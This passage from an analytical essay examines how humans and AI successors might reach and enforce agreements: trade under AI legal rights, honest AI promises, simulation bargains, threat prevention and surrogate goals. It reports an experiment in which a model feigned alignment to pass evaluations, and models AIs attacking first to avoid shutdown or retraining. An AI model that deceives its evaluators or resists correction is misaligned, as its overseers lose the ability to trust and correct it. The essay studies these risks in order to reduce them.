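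No test can fully reproduce the moment when the successors no longer need to fear humans. Salib and Goldstein mention an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately gave a version of Claude a bad goal, and the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. Successors that planned to break a treaty would likewise have reason to keep it until nobody could stop them. To establish that an AI would keep its promise, developers would therefore have to understand how it makes decisions instead of relying on its good behaviour.

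### Distance

If humans and AIs lived far enough apart, an attacker might lose more than it gained. In that case, even an AI that didn't care about keeping its promises would leave humans alone. International relations scholars call a situation *defence-dominant* when territory is much easier to hold than to conquer.

MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be defence-dominant, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, probably in full view of the defender. The attacker would see only where its targets had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them at random. The defender could also surround the system with dust, because hitting even a speck of dust at close to the speed of light causes a violent explosion. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

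Some of these defences would work better for AIs than for humans. A civilisation of computers could move its equipment around unpredictably, but a planet full of people follows an orbit that anyone can calculate. Faster attackers also give less warning. If a ship leaves a star ten light years away at half the speed of light, the defenders see the launch ten years before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, they get about five weeks. A ship sent only to smash a planet doesn't have to slow down, as one sent to capture a system would. Humans would probably need AIs to run their defences, and would need to be able to trust them.

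A sanctuary in the solar system would gain little from distance, because the successors would begin there too. MacAskill notes that the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Whoever captured that energy first could become much more powerful than everyone else without a war. A sanctuary around another star would be safer, but humans would have to survive alongside the AIs long enough to move there.

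Easy defence also makes the first division of space extremely important. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If the first to arrive can hold a system forever, whoever launches those spacecraft might permanently decide how space is divided. The two camps would need to agree on the division before the launch, and each would want to inspect what the spacecraft carry.

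The expansion of space would eventually make a treaty unnecessary, because no ship could cross from one group of galaxies to another. Humans and AIs who set off in opposite directions for very distant galaxies could lose contact long before neighbouring groups of galaxies did. Hänni's plan for a remote galaxy without AGI relies on this kind of isolation. But the journey would take billions of years, and the sleeping passengers would depend on machines the whole way.

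Distance that kept AIs from invading a human region would also keep them from stopping cruelty there, and would keep humans from stopping cruelty among the AIs. A camp that insisted on banning cruelty everywhere would have to build the ban into the settlers before they left. Messages could still reach places that armies couldn't, at least until cosmic expansion cut off signals too, so a persuasive message from an AI civilisation might do more harm to the human region than a fleet.

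### Trade under law

Salib and Goldstein's proposal applies to a much earlier period, when AI systems have roughly human abilities and neither side could be sure of winning a fight. They model each side as a player that can either attack, to try to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
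| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each score more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given them 3,000 each. An attack by humans here includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides towards this result. An AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap only 40% with the company's, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap 80%, and the police and courts will back the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish the AI won't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

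A legal right not to be shut down could help in theory. Humans could still make AIs work for them, but if humans had to treat the AIs better, obedience might be worth 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to humans. The AIs would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000 to them, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which is worth 3,000 to humans. But the result is fragile, because if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that 3,999 could give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000.

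Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. Without contract law, whichever side benefited first could break the deal. Without property rights, someone could seize what the AI had earned, and without the right to sue, people could force it to accept bad terms by threatening to damage it.

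Each trade in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. Both sides then do best by keeping the peace, as long as each expects the other to do so. If either expects an attack, attacking is still its best reply. Salib and Goldstein argue that passing a law on AI rights would also help, because it would show AIs that humans intended to trade.

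There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment in Israel, people who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could expect to replace the other's workers with cheaper copies of its own.

### When humans have nothing to sell

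Human labour may lose its value to AIs, which would end the gains from trade and, as Salib and Goldstein accept, the protection they provide. The model is also more sensitive to this risk than they suggest. They leave out any preference for earlier gains and say that including one would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But suppose each trade has some chance of being the last, perhaps because humans might have nothing to offer next time. The expected value of continued trade is then 3 divided by that chance. This exceeds the 5,000 from an attack only if the chance is below 0.06%, however long the game could continue. If the two sides traded once a day, a 0.06% chance per trade would be a risk of about 20% a year. At that rate of trade, an AI that expected human workers to be obsolete in two or three years would do better to attack now.

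If both sides knew exactly when trade would end, the peace could break down much earlier. Each would plan to attack on the last day, so each would want to attack the day before, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires the game to have no fixed end.

They also argue that humans could remain useful for longer than most people expect. Imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and never has enough computer chips. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would take computing time away from finding primes, so it might gain by paying humans to do the maintenance. Keeping humans alive wouldn't use up chips. If the AI were instead short of energy, which humans also need, it would have a reason to let them starve. Greater ability could help in this case, since an AI that built fusion reactors might no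 longer be short of energy.

Humans can't rely on this argument forever. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and had no use for their work, would have no reason to trade. Humans might still own land and shares, and AIs that relied on property law in dealing with one another might hesitate to weaken it. But a powerful group can rob a weak one without giving up its own legal system. King Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due, and the United States took the Black Hills while continuing to enforce contracts among settlers.

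Successionists would also find the proposed rights too narrow. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to keep secrets, because each could upset the balance of power. An AI without the first two rights could hardly become the kind of successor Faggella hopes for. Legal trade is therefore better suited to the years before a handover, when it could give both sides practice in keeping agreements. A distant sanctuary would gain even less from legal trade, because humans living far from the AIs would have almost nothing to trade with them.

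### An AI of good character

Some people keep promises even when nobody is watching and they would gain by breaking them, and an AI might do the same. One plan discussed among AI safety researchers is to look for such an AI while it is still about as capable as a human. People would offer it half the universe in return for a promise to prevent anyone from building other advanced AIs for 1,000 years, interfere with human life as little as possible, and then leave with its own kind. They would let it improve itself only after it had agreed.

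The AI would need to be completely honest and able to bind its future self, but it wouldn't need to share human values or obey orders. Such an AI couldn't agree to a deal while planning to cheat, because that would be a lie. If it wanted the deal, it would first have to become an AI that would carry it out. The AI would also make the promise itself, so humans wouldn't have to rely on successionists to promise on its behalf.

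A standard puzzle in decision theory shows why this could be rational. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to town if he promises to pay on arrival. The driver can tell whether the man would really pay once he was safe, and will leave him to die if he wouldn't. People who keep such promises do better than people who don't, even though they lose money each time they pay. But this works only because the driver can read the man's intentions, and people can't yet read an AI's intentions nearly as well.

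Dishonest AIs would also say yes, so developers would need to tell them apart from honest ones. Suppose, following one rough guess, that only one in ten billion human-level minds would keep such a promise to strange beings for what might feel like millions of years. If a test wrongly passed one dishonest mind in a million, it would pass about 10,000 dishonest minds for every honest one. Developers would need either a far better test or a way to make honesty much more common. The second would probably help more, because a dishonest mind that knew about the test could learn to pass it.

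An honest AI might also think that its promise didn't bind it. If people planned to switch it off for refusing, it could reasonably regard the agreement as extorted. Humans could lessen this problem by offering a generous share and a decent life to AIs that said no. Even then, an AI that meant to keep its promise might change so much while improving itself that it no longer cared about doing so.

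### An AI that may be in a simulation

Another proposal could give even a dishonest AI a reason to spare humans. If humans keep control of AI in some possible futures and become extremely rich, they could run many detailed simulations of societies like ours in which an AI has just taken over. They would reveal themselves and give the simulated AI ten real planets if it let people go on living freely on Earth, but nothing if it killed everyone.

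An AI that had just taken over the real world couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations. Let *s* be the probability it assigns to being in one. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it isn't. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare Earth if 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or *s* is above one in eleven. It would have to commit to sparing Earth before it became clever enough to work out whether its world was real.

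The AI might give up more than one planet by sparing Earth. If it lost a year because it couldn't turn Earth into a factory, about three galaxies would move out of reach. The simulators would have to offer more than three galaxies in return, but they could easily do that, since that many is a tiny fraction of those within reach.

The proposal has several weaknesses:

- AIs that had won could run simulations of their own and reward the opposite behaviour. The humans might still outbid them, because many people would pay a lot to save a world, whereas an AI that wanted only planets would gain little from such a contest.
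- The rich humans would have to keep a promise that nobody can force them to keep. They would already be safe, and they might prefer to spend the galaxies on themselves. A proposal meant to replace enforcement thus depends on another promise without any.
- Humans might have had almost no chance of keeping control. If their chance had been as low as that of winning 75 coin tosses in a row, about one in 40 billion trillion, all the stars within reach would buy the losers less than one. Defenders reply that the chance is surely much higher, and that other civilisations might pay as well.
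- The AI might not reason like this at all. It might think of many other possible simulators who wanted different things, or refuse to give up a real planet for an imaginary reward.

Even if the argument worked, it would protect only a minimum that an AI could provide with few resources. The AI might kill billions of people to win power and then leave the survivors alone. It would have no reason to honour the rest of a bargain, such as a larger human share or a ban on cruelty, unless it also expected the simulators to reward that.

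### What has to come first

The table begins with the mechanism that requires people to solve the least beforehand and ends with the one that requires the most.

| Mechanism | What people must already have solved | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation bargain | Nothing now, but humans must succeed in some possible future and then pay | The AI ignores the argument or doubts the payment |
| Trade under law | New laws, and courts that enforce AIs' rights against their owners | Humans have nothing to sell and can't resist |
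| An AI of good character | A test that almost no dishonest AI can pass | The AI fools the test or changes as it improves |
| A promise built into successors | A way to give nearly all powerful AIs a chosen goal, confirm it and make it last | One powerful line of AIs lacks the goal |
| AI-enforced treaty | All of the above for the enforcer, plus inspection of every military AI and an agreed text | Someone builds a stronger AI in secret, or the text is wrong |
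| Separation | Peace for long enough to move, and AI guards that humans can trust | The two sides share a solar system, or attacking turns out to be easy |

The mechanisms that need the least preparation are also the weakest once humans have lost their power. Trade under law is the only one that governments could begin soon by ordinary means, and it would stop working around the time humans came to need a sanctuary. It would mainly give people time to learn how to read an AI's goals, which nearly every mechanism below it in the table requires. Separation might then make a good promise last, but humans would already have to be safe when they set out. Humanists therefore have reason to refuse an irreversible handover until developers can show what goals the successors have. Successionists who care whether the successor is worthy need the same evidence.

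## Would willingness to bargain invite threats?

An AI that can bind itself to keep a treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat. A threat is a commitment to make things worse according to another party's values unless that party makes concessions. Bargaining makes threats easier to target, because each side has to reveal what it cares about most. If humanists show that they would give up a million galaxies to save Earth, someone with no interest in Earth might threaten it to get the galaxies.

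### Telling an offer from a threat

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat lots of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, she will spend the resources on things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

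An offer leaves the other side no worse off than if the two had never met. If Alice already kept animals in poor conditions, Bob would lose nothing by hearing her price for improving the conditions, because if he refused, the animals would live as they would have anyway.

Whether a successionist proposal is a threat depends on what each side would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. A proposal is not necessarily a threat just because humanists might well be safer if successionists didn't exist.

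| Proposal | What the proposer would do with no hope of influencing the other side | Offer or threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Successionists will leave humans the solar system if humans stop resisting | Use the solar system themselves | Offer |
| Successionists will wipe out humanity unless they get more data centres | Leave humans alone | Threat |
| Humanists will lift a ban on advanced AI in return for a sanctuary | Keep the ban | Offer |
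| Humanists will torture or delete digital minds unless AI companies close | Leave the digital minds alone | Threat |
| An AI company will race ahead unless humanists make concessions | Perhaps race, perhaps not | Could be either |

Suppose the company in the last row expects to make $5 billion more by racing than by developing AI slowly. It would race without a deal, so both sides may gain if humanists pay it $6 billion to slow down. But if racing would lose it $1 billion, perhaps because customers prefer a safer product, demanding the same payment is extortion. Humanists can't tell from what the company says which case they face, and, as usual, it is hard to know what someone would have done without a deal.

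The company also has a reason to mislead them. The situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, each player may claim to expect the other to swerve, whatever they believe, to justify driving straight.

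A single demand can combine an offer and a threat. Suppose a company that would otherwise have raced carefully says it will race recklessly unless humanists pay it to stop racing. The offer to stop is real, but the recklessness is a threat.

It can also be unclear whether humanists are making an offer or a threat. Even humans who couldn't win a war could bargain by promising not to delay an AI civilisation. That promise is an offer if they would resist in self-defence anyway. But if they would rather surrender than fight a hopeless war, they are threatening to destroy something only because successionists value it.

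### The cost of threats that someone carries out

People who make threats usually hope not to carry them out, since doing so sets back their own interests and gains them nothing directly. But they may still do it if they misjudge how stubborn the other side is, or fear that nobody will believe them again if they back down. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of the benefit of letting groups with different values bargain.

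In the earlier example, a successionist with a linear view assigned a value of 0.999 to a deal that gave humans 0.1% of resources, and 0.5 to a fight. Suppose that bargaining also leads someone to spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, for example by tormenting digital minds. If those resources do as much harm as they could have done good, the value of the deal falls only to about 0.98.

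But if they do 100 times as much harm, spending 0.5% of resources on threats lowers the value to 0.494. The successionist would then have done better to fight, provided the fight involved no such cruelty. At 1%, the future is slightly worse than an empty one.

A successionist might count the harm so heavily for several reasons. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. Others limit how good the future can be but not how bad. Creating a terrible life might also take far fewer resources than creating an equally good one. For someone who thinks that any cruelty anywhere ruins the future, carrying out a single threat could be enough to ruin it.

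Humanists who want only a secure home have less to fear from cruelty elsewhere. If a guaranteed sanctuary is worth 1 to them, a 1% chance that someone carries out a threat to destroy it lowers its value to 0.99, which is still much better than a fight with an even chance of losing everything.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Little public research exists on how to prevent this, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

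### Paying people to stop

An offer can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to end. Ord imagines a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to give it up. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because someone else will pay for the damage.

Paying AI companies to delay could also invite threats. Suppose governments paid $1 billion to every company that stopped developing advanced AI. Anyone who could set up a convincing company for $200 million would make $800 million by agreeing to close it. Existing companies might announce more reckless plans than they really had. A successionist who didn't mind whether humans survived might pretend to want them gone, because it costs more to buy off someone with a strong preference.

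Ord accepts that such incentives could use up much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas. He doubts they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they strongly believed were harmful. This is a good answer when people make many small trades and can learn from the results, but it is less reassuring about succession, because one of the new companies might build a superintelligence before governments noticed their mistake.

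Governments could pay only companies that were developing advanced AI before anyone suggested paying them, much as the Peace of Westphalia used 1624 as its reference year. But if a newcomer really could build a superintelligence, governments would still have to stop it or pay it.

### Refusing to give in

Another answer is to refuse to concede. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target gives in, but loses 2 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The threatener expects to gain only if the target has more than a one-in-six chance of giving in, so a target known to give in less often is not worth threatening.

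This works only if the threatener knows the policy and believes it. Otherwise the target will still receive threats and will suffer the consequences of refusing most of them. Few people would want their government to refuse on principle if the threat was human extinction.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann adds that threateners might punish anyone who adopts such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same, though he still thinks it might be worthwhile. Humanists who refused to give in to threats might also turn down real offers by mistake, such as one from a company that would otherwise have raced.

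Both sides can commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in their demands before they discover the clash. They could promise to back down if this happened, but each might worry that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

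### Making threats illegal

Laws against extortion work reasonably well within countries because the police are stronger than most extortionists. The two camps could similarly ban threats in a treaty and have an AI enforce it. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last.

A ban on threats would benefit some parties more than others. Humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI could keep copies of itself around many stars. AIs would therefore have less to fear from threats than humans would, and less reason to give up making them. They might ask for extra territory in return for agreeing to the ban, which would itself be close to extortion.

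### Giving threateners a harmless target

Some researchers have looked for ways to make threats harmless even when carried out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann later named it a *surrogate goal*, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She therefore makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, so the method doesn't prevent extortion. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her.

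People can't easily change what they care about, but designers could give an AI a goal like this. Humanists could build an AI negotiator that objected to the making of such a sphere as strongly as to the destruction of a city, and successionists could build one that objected to some other harmless act as strongly as to the torture of a million digital minds.

The harmless threat has to be about as attractive to Bob as the original one. If making the sphere is much easier than murder, he will extort money more often, and if it is much harder, he will go back to threatening murder. Bob and Alice may also have private information about how bad carrying out each threat would be for them. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making the harmless threat somewhat more attractive to allow for this, though that would weaken Alice's bargaining position.

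Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. People usually judge what others care about by watching what they do, but Alice doesn't want to waste her life guarding the world's platinum to convince him. An AI's designers could avoid this problem if they could show outsiders its goals.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could treat two kinds of threat alike. In one of its 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would normally give in to the first.

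Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method. In that method, the model checked whether someone was threatening to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the new version without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5%.

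These models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. The experiment also tested only the targets of threats, so it is unclear whether a real extortionist would believe that a model had a new goal and switch to burning money.

### Making a clash less destructive

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up. By default both representatives bring armies, because an unarmed country would be open to invasion. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

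The countries could instead agree to send their representatives without armies, and instruct them to treat conflicting demands as if they were still as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's score first.

| What the representatives do | Result with armies | Score they must use without armies | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
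| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice with the same scores, so they should behave as they would with armies. The countries don't need to predict how they will behave. If both representatives demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the result is the same. Suppose each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. With armies, war breaks out in one case in 16 and each country can expect 0.75, compared with 1 without armies.

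Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's. If only one disarmed, the armed country would get 5 and the unarmed one −5.

Humanists and successionists could similarly have AIs negotiate for them and agree that, if the talks failed, a simulated war would decide the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also describes two parties bargaining over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree in advance that, if their demands clashed, each would try to seize control without using such a device. They would still fight, but would be less likely to destroy everything. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show how programs that can read each other's code could renegotiate in this way.

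These methods make failed bargaining less harmful, but that may encourage each side to demand more. A side that would ask for 60% if failure meant war might ask for 90% if it meant only a simulated war. The other side should agree to these methods only if it can check that agreeing won't raise the demands it faces. The loser of a simulated war might also start a real one.

The parties might also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Side payments made safe improvements available more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could argue over who should pay whom.

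### Who decides what counts as a threat?

The two camps can't ban threats, or reliably refuse to give in to them, without deciding which acts are threats. They would disagree about humanist resistance, which humanists would call self-defence and successionists would call extortion. The decision would affect how much each side got. Under Nash's rule, humanists with a 0.05% chance of winning a war would get 0.1% of everything if they could use the damage the war would do as bargaining power, but only 0.025% if a ban on threats prevented this. The difference is about 15 million galaxies.

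The two camps would disagree about racing for the same reason. Humanists should expect to pay companies to stop if racing is a legitimate business plan, but companies should stop without payment if it threatens everyone's life. Asking what would have happened if the camps had never met doesn't settle this, because they have always lived alongside each other. AI companies already plan around laws, protests and rivals, so nobody can observe how fast they would go without opposition.

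The two camps could start by banning acts that hardly anyone on either side wants to do for their own sake, such as torturing digital minds or releasing a plague. They would still have to bargain over whether racing to build AI and blocking it count as threats, and these are the two sides' main sources of power today.

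## May human survival be bargained over at all?

A bargain could be free of threats, benefit both sides and last for a billion years, and still be wrong to make. Some people would object to its terms, and others to a handful of people signing it for everyone else. Some would refuse to negotiate with people whose views they find repellent, or to weigh human survival against galaxies at all.

### Rotten compromises

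The philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks that compromise is usually good, and very good when made for the sake of peace, even if it sacrifices some justice. The New York Review of Books quotes his remark that peace "can be justified without being just". But in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), a talk about his book of that name, he makes an exception for *rotten* compromises, which are agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime. An inhuman regime, in his sense, combines cruelty with humiliation and so doesn't treat humans as humans. Margalit thinks people must avoid such agreements "come what may".

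The terms can make a compromise rotten. The framers of the US Constitution accepted slavery to form the Union, and they required free states to return people who had escaped. Margalit concludes that this spoiled the whole agreement, calling it "a cockroach in the soup" rather than a fly in the ointment. He doesn't excuse the framers as men of their time, because abolition was already a real option.

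A compromise can also be rotten because of who signs it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia where many Germans lived, in return for a promise to demand no more territory. Margalit thinks the pact was rotten because Hitler wanted to destroy morality itself. Margalit doesn't think the terms were shamefully bad, and he accepts that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, sincerely wanted peace.

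A treaty that let AIs kill most people and keep a few thousand in comfort would plainly be rotten, but the terms of one that left humans safe and free in their own region and gave AIs the distant galaxies would not be. A handover in which humans lived well but had no more say than pets is harder to classify. It might be humiliating, but without cruelty it would not meet Margalit's definition of a rotten compromise, so he might call it shabby instead.

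A treaty could also be rotten because of what it let humans do. One that allowed them to own and torment conscious digital minds, and required AIs to return any that escaped, would closely resemble the clause about escaped slaves. Margalit's definition doesn't cover such a treaty, because he bases morality on membership of the human species. Successionists would reject that basis, and so might many humanists who care about animals.

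A signatory who planned to exterminate unwilling people would obviously invite comparison with Hitler. But Margalit warns against seeing every compromise as another Munich. He tells of a man who beats a whistling kettle because he hates steam locomotives and believes in killing them young. According to Commonweal, he also distinguishes degrees of evil, and thinks compromise with Stalin was more acceptable than with Hitler. A symposium guest who says human extinction would be fine holds an alarming opinion, but he hasn't killed anyone.

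Margalit treats coercion separately. He thinks a deal with an inhuman regime may be permissible if the regime has nuclear weapons and can make every option much worse than the present. Humans facing an AI that could kill them all would be in a similar position. Few people would blame them for accepting bad terms, though people might blame whoever allowed the situation to arise.

### Protecting people without approving of their replacement

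Humanists can negotiate protections against replacement without conceding that replacing humanity could be acceptable, though negotiating over survival may feel to them like conceding it. The philosopher John Rawls explains how this is possible in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), which contrasts two kinds of agreement.

A *modus vivendi* resembles a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. The states write it so that neither would gain by breaking it, and each keeps it out of self-interest, including concern for its reputation. If conditions changed, either might pursue its aims at the other's expense. A humanist could sign such a treaty while still believing that succession would be monstrous.

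In an *overlapping consensus*, people support the same principles for different moral reasons. In Rawls's example, one person's faith teaches toleration, another follows the philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third thinks that the values of a just democracy normally outweigh other values. Rawls's test is whether each would still support the principles if their own side became dominant, which Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have done.

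Humanists concede the least under a modus vivendi, but it also protects them the least once they are weak. Self-interest can sometimes sustain an agreement when power shifts. Parties that lose an election, for example, usually accept the result because they hope to win the next one. Humans who had handed over everything outside a sanctuary would have no similar hope of regaining power.

An overlapping consensus would require the camps to share a principle, but not a view of succession. They might agree that nobody may kill or expel people to make room for better beings. A humanist could support this because they believe human lives are precious. A successionist like Faggella could support it because they believe an AI that murdered its makers would not be a worthy successor. Neither would have to say replacement was acceptable, and the successionist could still hope humans would one day choose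 it. The successors would need to hold the principle too, for reasons that didn't depend on humans being strong.

### Who has the right to sign?

Czechoslovakia's diplomats were not in the room when the four powers at Munich gave away part of their country, according to Foreword Reviews' review of Margalit's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*. Margalit doesn't think their exclusion made the pact rotten, but the Czechoslovaks had good reason to resent it. If a few technologists and philosophers settled the future of eight billion people, everyone else could make the same complaint. Ord warns that a moral trade may be worse by the standards of outsiders, and his warning matters much more here because nearly everyone would be an outsider.

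The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains the test of legitimacy in Rawls's later work. People may use political power over one another only under basic arrangements that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens must be able to endorse these arrangements freely, and not because someone dominates them, manipulates them or keeps them uninformed.

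This test doesn't require everyone's consent, because one person could then block a treaty that would save everyone. But a secret deal between AI companies would fail it, and so would a referendum held after persuasive AIs had spent a year trying to sway voters.

Some promises need less consent than others. Nobody needs permission to promise not to kill people, so an AI company could commit itself today to leaving humanity a sanctuary, and the public could only gain. People can also bargain with their own money, labour and computer chips, but they have no right to give up other people's homes, votes or freedom to resist. A humanist organisation could end its own campaign against advanced AI, but it couldn't promise that the public would stop objecting. Only governments could come close to making that promise, and no voters have authorised a government to give away the universe outside the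 sanctuary.

The lack of consent is as much an objection to building AI successors without a bargain as it is to bargaining over human survival. If negotiations had to wait until everyone had a representative, AI companies could keep developing AI in the meantime.

A right to opt out could partly replace consent. Hänni would ask every living person whether they wanted to move to a galaxy without AGI. But a right to leave is worth much less to someone who has to abandon their home to use it. It would be fairer to let humans stay and make the AIs move, because a person who ignored the arrangement would then keep what they had. An opt-out still wouldn't help someone who objected to what AIs did elsewhere, or children whose parents had chosen for them.

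Future people can't consent to anything yet, and neither can AIs that nobody has built. Designers could also train those AIs to be delighted with whatever share the treaty gave them, so the AIs' consent would show only what the designers wanted. A better test would be whether AIs with many different values, including AIs that nobody had trained to like the terms, could reasonably accept them.

### Would a veto for humans exclude the majority?

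Bentham's Bulldog argues that concern about consent favors handing over control. Nearly all future beings with feelings will probably be digital, and if they are very numerous, humans can stay in charge only by denying them political power. A rule meant to stop humans from losing their say would then exclude far more beings than it protected. If there were a quadrillion digital minds for every human, even a 1% chance that such minds have feelings would mean excluding an expected ten trillion feeling beings per human.

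Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Few people mind that children can't vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. If taking away one person's vote would have prevented a war that wiped out a continent, it would have been worth it.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If votes matter only because of their results, digital minds lose nothing by not voting in a society that treats them well. Their complaint would then be about cruelty, which a treaty could ban without giving them control. The comparison with children also has a weakness, because children get the vote when they grow up, whereas humans who handed over control might never get it back.

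The number of digital minds also depends on what people decide. Nobody can disenfranchise a mind that never exists, and voting would be pointless if one side could win by manufacturing voters. Humans therefore have good reason to agree on political rules before creating digital minds in large numbers. Once those minds exist, it will be much harder to justify denying them a say on the grounds that humans were here first. But even if Bentham's Bulldog is right about power, the argument doesn't support extinction, because humans would be a small minority and democracies are supposed to protect minorities.

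### Should an unpopular view get a share?

Negotiating can itself be a concession. Margalit points out that a compromise recognizes the other side as a legitimate partner, and that governments can find this recognition harder to grant than anything they later give up. His examples include Spain's dealings with ETA, an armed Basque separatist group. Humanists who negotiated with people who would accept human extinction would likewise be treating a fringe opinion as one of the two main positions on the future.

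But popularity is a poor guide to moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that any earlier society avoided systematic discrimination, needless war and officially approved torture. It would be surprising if ours were the first to make no terrible mistake. That is a reason to leave some room for unpopular views, in case one of them is right.

If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would like AIs to decide as if they were a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept each theory after ideal reflection. In one example, half the seats go to the view that we should maximize total wellbeing, 30% to the view that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% to the view that an extra life is good only above a certain level of wellbeing. Successionists' share of the seats might be much larger or much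 smaller than their support in today's polls. Nobody knows how to allocate the seats, because that depends on what people would think after reflection they haven't done.

Rawls's account of reasonable citizens supports a limit on who gets a share. Reasonable citizens can believe almost anything about God and the good life, but they won't force their beliefs on others who are also looking for rules that everyone can accept, even if they belong to a majority that could. Someone who would kill people to make room for better beings fails this test, and so does a humanist who would destroy conscious AIs to keep space for humans. The test applies to how people pursue a future, so someone can pass it while hoping for something that others find horrifying.

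Successionists therefore need not all be judged alike. One might hope that people will come to prefer AI heirs to children, so that humanity slowly dwindles without anyone dying early. Humanists could see this as a tragedy and still admit that it came about through free choices. Another successionist might release an AI expecting it to kill everyone. A treaty could give the first a share of outer space and treat the second as a would-be murderer.

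Economic competition could produce a less clear case. Suppose AIs outbid humans for land and energy until people could no longer afford to raise children. Nobody would have attacked anyone or broken a law, but few people would have chosen the result. If peaceful succession is to mean more than succession without violence, humans must have enough resources to refuse it.

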